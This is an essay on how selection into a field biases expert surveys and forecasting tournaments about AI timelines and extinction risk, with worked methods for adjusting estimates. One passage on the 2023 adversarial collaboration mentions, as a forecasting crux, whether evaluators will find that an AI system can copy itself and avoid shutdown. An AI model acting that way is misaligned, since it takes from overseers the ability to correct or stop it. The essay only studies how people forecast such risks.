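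About 87% of the surveyed researchers thought AI's benefits at least match its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. If selection into the field explained the whole difference, people who think so would be about five times as likely to become AI researchers as people who don't. Some of the difference may instead come from the researchers' knowledge of AI, or from nationality, since they came from 92 countries. Critics who suspect that surveys of AI researchers exaggerate concern usually consider only who answers. But even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, a fivefold selection into the field would more than offset this, provided both acted on the same belief.

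### Surveys published in 2026

When people know the subject of an event in advance, the audience can hold very different views from AI researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI authors. If the spread of opinion is 1.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier example, a poll of only the most worried 5% of AI authors would find a median of 50%.

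Selection probably isn't the only cause of that difference. The paper also lists differences between the two populations, a change in wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress. Even so, the contrast supports Grace and colleagues' decision to keep their invitation vague.

Panels chosen for their expertise in risk have a similar problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgments from 272 specialists in AI risk and warns that experts who volunteer for such studies may be more concerned than the wider expert population. It also notes that its participants are not forecasters with a record of accuracy.

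*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, and a preference for slower progress does not imply support for stopping it.

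If we ignore that difference and suppose that nobody changed their mind, supporters of slowing down would have to be at least 1.9 times as overrepresented in the new survey as in the old one. That factor exceeds the demographic differences in the 2023 survey, so some change of opinion seems likely. To measure it, researchers would need to repeat the 2023 question with the same kind of invitation, payment and sample.

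## Forecasting tournaments and panels

Surveys show how far AI researchers' views differ from other people's, but not whose are closer to the truth, because nobody knows yet when human-level AI will arrive or what it will do. Forecasting tournaments can partly settle this by also asking questions that resolve within a few years. If specialists joined the field because of good early information, they should predict AI progress better than outsiders do. If they differ only in temperament, they should do better only if events happen to go the way they already leaned.

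Tournaments can also give people a reason to state their real beliefs. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects to score 0.21 by reporting 30% and 0.25 by reporting 50%.

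### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains, it brought together specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and superforecasters with a record of accuracy on short-term questions. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these two numbers the other way round, but also records 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI.)

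The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later debated in mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on it, and could win money for persuasive arguments as well as for good forecasts.

Hadshar reports these median estimates for AI:

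| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Only 29 or 30 AI experts answered these questions. Their odds of extinction by 2100 were about eight times as high as those of the superforecasters, a gap of 2.1 in log-odds. If the spread of opinion is 1.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier examples, that gap is 1.4 standard deviations. If an entry filter admitted one person in a hundred, and belief had a correlation of 0.3 with the entry score, selection would shift the average belief by 0.8 standard deviations, which could explain a little over half of the gap.

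Different AGI timelines explain much less of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. Without that assumption, the same superforecasters had given a median of 0.225% and the experts 2%. The experts' odds were therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still about six times with it.

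These estimates may depend heavily on how the institute asked for them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, warns that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the participants, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. But even a small fraction of that effect would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

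### Why months of debate changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and outsiders did not materially change each other's forecasts in four months. This is hard to explain if their forecasts differed because the specialists knew facts that the outsiders hadn't heard, since the specialists had time, an audience and a cash incentive to share those facts.

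Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. These believers also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts, as we would expect if they neglected selection and treated their colleagues as a fair sample of informed opinion.

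Fatigue may have contributed too. One participant said that by the time the two sides met, people had been working for months and no longer had to post in the discussions. Another described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Both accounts suggest that the tournament was a weaker test of persuasion than one might expect from its four-month length.

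The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-run forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Participants who scored well gave lower risk estimates. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, although that fifth was only five people.

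Hadshar reports some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-run questions, but the scores also depend on who took part. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members had often discussed forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. A high score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the larger group of participants.

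### Selection on both sides

The experts were selected at several stages. The institute recruited them through organisations working on existential risk, university departments and companies, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI. Experts also dropped out much more often than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%). If AI experts dropped out at the same rate as experts overall, and all those who left would have put the probability of extinction below 3%, then about three quarters of the AI experts who started would have given estimates below 3%.

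Selection could also have lowered the superforecasters' estimates. A forecaster who looked into AI and concluded that the risk was 10% might have left forecasting for a job in AI safety. That person would then count as an expert, and the remaining superforecasters would be those who hadn't found the arguments for AI risk convincing.

Suppose the most worried fifth of all would-be superforecasters had left for AI safety. The median of those who remained would be the 40th percentile of the original group. With a spread of 1.5 in log-odds, the original median for extinction by 2100 would have been about 0.55%, instead of 0.38%. With twice that spread, it would have been 0.8%. Even departures on this implausible scale would leave most of the gap to the experts' 3% unexplained.

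The way people become superforecasters is probably a more important filter. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Expecting little to change is often a good strategy on questions that resolve within a year or two, so such tournaments may favour people who are temperamentally sceptical of upheaval. That scepticism could make their forecasts of unprecedented events less accurate.

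Forecasters with good records don't all share the superforecasters' view of AI. Hadshar lists a January 2023 forecast by Samotsvety, Sempere's group, that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%. The tournament's superforecasters answered a different question, giving a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

### Who was right about AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each group's probabilities with the outcomes. Four of the outcomes concerned AI: scores on three tests (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading) and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

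| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer every time. Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65, enough to raise a reader's confidence in the experts' view from 50% to 98%. But a single surge in language models drove all four. If they amount to only one independent result, the typical ratio of 2.8 raises that confidence to 74%, so the right figure lies between 74% and 98%.

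*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar result from an earlier contest, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters hired through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus did best. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The specialists seem to have learned faster from feedback, perhaps because they could tell which of their assumptions had failed.

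These results are evidence that specialists knew something, but they could also reflect an optimistic temperament that happened to suit the period. If AI had stalled in 2022, people who expected progress would have scored badly whether their reasons were good or bad.

Experts had an advantage on AI, but across all the resolved questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own domains were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

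The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks for 2100 were all close to zero. This gives readers no reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction risk based on its short-run record. But it is weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, because the participants were all fairly skilled, which leaves little variation in accuracy to correlate with anything, and their scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The finding fits the earlier point that feedback should correct a specialist's forecasts of capabilities long before it corrects beliefs about extinction.

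### Recruiting people because they disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different design, called an adversarial collaboration. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

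The institute chose people on both sides for their opinions, so we can't infer informed opinion in general from their average. The benefit is that each side had committed opponents to answer, who would be missing from a field that doubters avoid. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking to the other side, and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

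Their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 still barely converged. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Some of that movement also had other causes, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public had given AI risk after GPT-4's release.

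Choosing people who strongly disagreed may have made agreement less likely. People with extreme opinions have often already heard the opposing arguments and rejected them, so ordinary outsiders might have changed their views more. Still, 80 hours is far more than the few minutes of reading that failed to change many minds in Field's experiment. The result counts against the theory that sceptics disagree only because they haven't heard the arguments.

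The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. In its example of a good crux for a sceptic who starts at 1%, the event has a 20% chance of happening, and the sceptic would move to about 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. These are big changes for the sceptic, but even the rise to 3.4% would hardly narrow the gap with someone at 25%.

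Much of the disagreement was about speed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Someone could easily have an outlook of that kind before choosing between AI safety and general forecasting.

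### Paying outsiders to study the case

Another way to weaken the filter is to pay outsiders to read the specialists' arguments. Unconvinced readers normally stop early, as in the example of the four rounds of argument, but payment keeps them reading to the end. Superforecasters were paid to read the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

Carlsmith's report suits this kind of review because it divides the argument into steps. Hadshar lists the probabilities he gave to four of them for 2070:

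1. Building advanced AI systems that plan and act becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems then seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion (65%).

Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps holding, so multiplying them gives about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe was lower, 5%, because such damage might not amount to one.

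A reviewer who accepts the first two steps but gives the third 10% and the fourth 20% reaches an overall estimate of about 1%. The specialist then knows which claims to defend, which the 1% estimate alone wouldn't show. But the method can magnify small differences in temperament. A slightly more sceptical reviewer who lowers each of the four figures by a third reaches an overall estimate of 2.7% instead of 14%.

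Paying the outsiders doesn't correct the imbalance that Sempere described, because they are still reading what one side spent years producing. Anyone commissioning such a review could also pay some of the outsiders to write an equally thorough case for safety.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest continuing project of this kind, which began in June 2025. In it, 339 experts answer five or six forecasting questions a month, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and further rewards depend on accuracy.

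The organisers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, staff of leading AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and 172 people recommended by other invitees. Of the 4,013 people on the main lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry.

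Unusually, Murphy and colleagues could compare respondents with invitees on something close to prior belief. They found ties to effective altruism, defined broadly enough to include anyone working on AI safety, among 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, so people with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them. This is close to the threefold effect that one commenter on the 2023 survey of AI authors had thought implausible. Staff of the leading AI companies were underrepresented to a similar extent, making up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents.

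Reweighting the answers to undo these imbalances made no meaningful difference. This is more reassuring than the same result from weighting by country or seniority, because ties to effective altruism are plausibly correlated with views about AI. But the effect could only have been modest, since halving the weight of everyone with such ties would have moved the median by only about 0.2 standard deviations even if all their forecasts had been above it. Also, most of the questions concern AI's progress and use, so the result doesn't show that reweighting would leave estimates of extinction risk unchanged.

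The panel's forecasts suggest that specialists' beliefs about timing no longer differ much by occupation. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and superforecasters expected only slightly slower progress. The outliers were the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Their position and incentives make these executives unusual even within their industry, so their predictions are not representative of expert opinion.

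The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects this to happen by 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. In the 2022 tournament, which asked about a somewhat different milestone, "advanced AI", superforecasters expected it in 2060 and experts in 2046.

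The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in 2025 and again nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half while both groups watched AI improve, whereas months of argument in the 2022 tournament had hardly changed anyone's views. The scale measures importance rather than danger, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the two groups are converging on extinction risk.

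### Problems with the panel's questions

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the panel predicted 23% of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The result has been widely quoted as experts seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, a question the panel did not answer.

The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. If the forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the correct answer is 36%. An answer of 23% would imply only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. Many people probably missed the distinction, including a superforecaster on the panel who later admitted it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, but nobody can tell which question each person had in mind.

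Karger defended the format because researchers can score a prediction about the panel's vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. titotal accepts this but recommends also asking people directly how likely they think rapid progress is. That seems right, especially since selection affects the vote too. The 2050 date for AGI also depends on a future vote by panel members. If doubters leave the panel, a majority could declare AGI sooner without any change in AI or in anyone's opinion. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first two surveys, but by only 4% between the next two.

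*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that the same question offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario, in which household robots can load a dishwasher and make coffee, would still have to choose "slow", so the results can't distinguish a strong sceptic from someone who expects useful household robots within five years.

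Short summaries can also mislead by leaving out what forecasters think their predictions mean. In February 2026, the institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting, because they expected that by 2028 AI would beat a benchmark based on superforecasters' accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) replies that many of them also thought beating the benchmark would prove little, since it favours data-rich questions and gives AI systems many attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in playing down the milestone, but it quotes the participants' explanations.

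### The 2015 correction in hindsight

AI Impacts' 2015 correction for selection added at most about 17 years to AGI researchers' median date for human-level AI, moving it from 2033 to 2050 at the latest. The full 17-year correction will have made the forecast more accurate if human-level AI arrives after the middle of 2041, halfway between the two dates, and less accurate if it arrives earlier.

The correction still looks more likely to help than to hurt, based on the panel's 2026 forecasts. The experts' medians imply roughly a 25% chance of AGI before the middle of 2041. But the panel's definition of AGI is demanding, and its members have been underestimating progress. In the same survey, they expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours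 for one model.

Progress since then makes the correction look riskier. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People who added 17 years in 2015 may still be right about the date, but they would have been poorly prepared for the past four years.

If human-level AI arrives by 2033, that would be only one case in which enthusiasts' dates needed no correction. Suppose that specialists are too optimistic about their technology in 80% of fields according to one theory, and in 50% according to another. A field where they were right favours the second theory by a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. This is modest evidence, and it disappears if people revisit old forecasts only for technologies that succeeded.

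Two other technologies in the 2022 tournament fell short of both groups' forecasts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about all three technologies, but were closer to the truth only about AI. Each failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, so the two together would almost exactly cancel the evidence from AI's success.

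## Adjusting AI timeline and risk estimates for selection

Readers of AI forecasts often find one figure from specialists and a milder one from outsiders, without knowing how much of the difference comes from who joined the field. They can still work out what each plausible answer implies and report a range. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the target population before looking at anyone's estimates.
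2. List the filters between that population and the people who answered, and note which way each one probably moves the estimate.
3. Choose a range for the share of the specialist–outsider gap that selection explains.
4. Move the specialists' estimate towards the outsiders' by that share, using log-odds for probabilities and logarithms for waiting times.
5. Report the results for the whole range of shares, next to the two original figures.

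### Two worked examples

Suppose specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and informed outsiders put it at 2%. In log-odds these are −1.39 and −3.89, a gap of about 2.5. A reader who thinks selection explains half the gap subtracts 1.25 from the specialists' −1.39 and gets −2.64, or about 7%.

Suppose also that specialists expect human-level AI in 5 years and outsiders expect it in 20. Removing the whole gap means multiplying the specialists' estimate by 4. Removing half of the gap on a logarithmic scale means multiplying it by 2, the square root of 4, which gives 10 years.

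| Share of the gap removed | Risk estimate | Timeline estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None (specialists) | 20% | 5 years |
| A quarter | 12% | 7 years |
| Half | 7% | 10 years |
| Three quarters | 4% | 14 years |
| All (outsiders) | 2% | 20 years |

The choice of scale affects the answer. Halving the gap between the outsiders' 2% and the specialists' 20% gives 11% in percentage points but 7% in log odds. In terms of odds, 11% is much closer to the specialists' view, because going from 2% to 11% multiplies the odds by six, while going from 11% to 20% only doubles them. Scale also matters for waiting times if optimism shortens them all by the same proportion, as the planning fallacy might.

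A reader who needs a single probability should average the results instead of taking the middle one. If a quarter, a half and three quarters seem equally likely, the average result is 7.4%, slightly above the middle result of 6.7%.

Moving the median of a timeline estimate later should still leave some probability on early dates. Suppose there is about a two-thirds chance that the wait for human-level AI will be between one third of the median and three times the median. A reader who moves the median from 5 years to 10 should still assign about a 26% chance to arrival within 5 years. Someone planning for safety may care more about that chance of early arrival than about the median.

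### Choosing the target population

Nobody can poll the target population directly, because it consists of people who know what specialists know but didn't choose the subject. The outsiders' answers serve as an estimate of what such people would have believed before studying it, so the outsiders should resemble the specialists in everything except their choice of field. For a timeline estimate, machine-learning researchers who don't work on advanced AI are a reasonable choice. Catastrophic risk also depends on how governments, companies and armies would react, so the target population for a risk estimate should include people who study those institutions. The general public is a poor choice for both estimates, because many respondents have hardly thought about the question.

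The choice of outsiders can matter as much as the share of the gap removed. If the outsiders say 0.2% instead of 2%, removing half of the gap gives 2% instead of 7%. Anyone who picks the outsiders after seeing their estimates can therefore get almost any answer they like. Outsiders' figures far below 1% are also suspect, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's answers in that range can depend heavily on whether people respond in odds or percentages.

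Outsiders are a selected group too. If forecasting attracts people who doubt that the world will change much, and this lowers forecasters' log-odds by 0.5, then the specialists' estimate should move towards 3.3% instead of 2%. Removing half of the smaller gap between the specialists' estimate and 3.3% gives 8%.

### How much of the gap to remove

Selection accounts only for the part of the gap that dates from the recruits' first day, and a reader should keep whatever early signals contributed to that part. If f is the fraction of today's gap that dates from entry, and w is again the share of variation in belief that comes from signals, then

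share to remove = f × (1 − w).

If w is a quarter, the shares in the table correspond to f values of one third, two thirds and one. A reader who removes three quarters of the gap therefore assumes either that specialists have learned nothing relevant since they joined or that w is even lower than a quarter.

The truncated-normal table offers a rough check. If the spread of opinion in log-odds is 1.5 and belief has a correlation of 0.3 with the entry score, selection shifts the average by 0.8 in a field that admits one person in ten and by 1.8 in a field that admits one in 10,000. Those shifts are 32% and 71% of the gap in the risk example. Keeping a quarter of each shift as signal leaves 24% to 53% of the gap to remove. A stronger correlation would raise both figures.

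Several kinds of evidence should raise the share:

- New recruits already agree with their senior colleagues when they arrive.
- Recruits cite only public arguments, which outsiders have also seen, as their reason for joining.
- Outsiders study the specialists' case at length and hardly move. (This is weaker evidence if the organisers picked the most committed sceptics.)
- The question gives specialists little feedback, so their opening bias has had no chance to wear off.

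Other evidence should lower it:

- Specialists predict near-term developments better than outsiders do.
- Outsiders move towards the specialists as events unfold.
- People who entered the field for unrelated reasons, or to prove it wrong, come to share its view.
- Worried people have left the field, so that its remaining members understate the concern of those who entered.

By these standards, the share should be smaller for timelines than for extinction risk. AI specialists came closer than superforecasters on all four AI questions resolved so far from the 2022 tournament, and superforecasters have since moved their dates for advanced AI closer to the specialists' dates. For timelines, a quarter therefore seems more defensible than three quarters. On extinction, months of debate barely changed either side's estimates and nobody has received any feedback, so a share between a half and three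 quarters seems reasonable. In the examples, these shares would give about 7 years for the timeline and 4% to 7% for the risk. The shares are judgments, and a survey of recruits on their first day could easily overturn them.

The share can also exceed one, as in the earlier example of AGI recruits who later discovered obstacles. It is negative if the filters together favoured people with milder views than average.

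### Weighting groups by size

Instead of estimating the share, a reader could weight each group by its size. If specialists are 1% of the target population, the weighted average of the log-odds gives a risk of about 2%, almost exactly the outsiders' figure. If the reader defines the population so that half are specialists, the same calculation gives 7%.

Weighting by size is therefore the same adjustment, with the share set by headcount. It is easy to do and is the right method for estimating what a population currently believes. When used to estimate what is true, however, it discounts everything specialists have learned as if it were bias, and the discount is larger for smaller specialties. A field of ten people who had discovered something important would have almost no effect on the result.

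### Weighting people by accuracy

A third option is to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The best-known way to do this is the classical method, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the questions of interest and for about ten or more test questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers then weight each expert by the product of two scores, statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges.

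The first score drops sharply with overconfidence. On ten test questions, an expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, scores about 0.55. An expert who misses four, two at each end, scores about 0.10, and one who misses six scores about 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets more than five times the weight of the second and about 300 times the weight of the third. The method also gives no weight to experts below a cutoff.

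In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the results on the rest. Accuracy weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The accuracy-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated (an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.54), but their narrower ranges more than offset the loss in calibration.

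Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. Shuffling almost never reproduced the differences among experts in the real panels, which means that some experts were consistently better than others, not just luckier. Any method that weights experts by accuracy depends on this being true.

Cooke invented the method, so independent tests are valuable, and their results are less favourable. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied it to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and found that it can improve on equal weights but doesn't always. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared it with equal weights and a structured group discussion while planning a clinical trial for motor neurone disease. All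 three methods did better than individual experts, and the discussion did best.

The main burden is writing and answering good test questions. Hemming and colleagues say these should draw on the same knowledge as the real question, use the same format and preferably concern the future. Ten questions may be too few to separate skill from luck. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments.

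Weighting forecasters by accuracy suits AI timelines fairly well, because organisers can ask about next year's benchmark scores, spending and computing power. It suits extinction risk less well, because no test question closely resembles it. Enthusiastic people may predict benchmark scores better during a boom, and weighting would then give them more influence over the extinction estimate, although nobody has tested whether enthusiasm helps there. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy barely correlated with estimates of long-run risk, so weighting would probably have changed those estimates very little. Weighting also can't add the views of people who never joined the panel.

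This research suggests asking experts for ranges as well as best guesses, which takes little extra effort. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their median estimates averaged 533, while the true number was 200. Combining their full distributions with equal weights gave a median close to 200. Across all the studies, combining distributions instead of averaging medians brought estimates substantially closer to the truth, even without weighting experts by accuracy.

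### Setting testimony aside

A reader could also ignore everyone's probabilities and judge the arguments. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* supports ignoring the probabilities in policy decisions. Judging the arguments avoids the problem of who answered the survey and can uncover a flaw that every specialist has missed.

Judging the arguments directly instead of relying on experts takes a lot of time and doesn't escape selection. The arguments that reach a reader have also been selected, and the reader's temperament biases the judgment in place of the specialists'. Someone without technical training may end up judging which side writes better. A government that refuses to use any probability must still decide how much to spend on safety, and that decision implies some view of how large the risk is.

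An unreliable estimate can still be useful if the decision doesn't depend on its exact value. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost when the risk exceeds 1%. Every figure in the table, from 2% to 20%, then supports the measure, and the reader doesn't need to know how much of the gap selection explains. If the measure is worthwhile only above 10%, the decision depends on whether selection explains more than about a third of the gap. The reader then has a reason to study the arguments or pay for a better survey.

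For a reader who has already studied the specialists' arguments, their 20% adds something only to the extent that specialists judge such arguments better.

### Selection among threats

Even a representative panel could overestimate the risk from AI, because selection affects which threats people ask about as well as who answers. Organisers ask about AI more often than about supervolcanoes partly because earlier estimates for AI were high, and estimates that are too high are more likely to attract attention than estimates that are too low.

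James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. When people rank options by noisy estimates, the top option's estimate tends to be too high, even if every estimate was unbiased before the ranking. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their examples in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. If three options have the same true value and independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54.

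The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. So the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

The curse weakens when the true values are far apart, because errors then seldom change the ranking. This effect is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation of error apart, they gave an average overestimate of 0.22, which they later corrected to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler 2007). Errors that affect all the options equally also weaken the curse, since they don't change the order.

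Professionals often overlook the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a leading management journal and found that all but two evaluated their chosen policies with a method prone to this kind of overestimate.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a decision may be good even though the value attached to it is too high. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

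The choice can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50. The other nine labels can be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60. A buyer who trusts the labels takes the box labeled 60, but it holds only 45 coins, as do the other eight boxes with unreliable labels.

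### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's solution is to combine each estimate with a prior value before ranking the options. For normally distributed values and errors,

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior value,

where

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

The spreads are standard deviations. If the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, α is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the errors are much larger than those differences, α is close to zero and the estimate moves almost all the way to the prior.

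Estimates of extinction risk vary by orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their base-10 logarithms. Suppose true risks have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude around a prior of one in a million, and errors have a standard deviation of two. Then α is 1/(1+4), or 0.2. An estimate of 10% is five orders of magnitude above the prior, so the adjusted estimate should be 0.2 × 5, or one, order of magnitude above it, which is one in 100,000.

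That figure is a median. Some plausible values are far higher, so the average probability is about eight times the median, or one in 12,000. A reader deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average.

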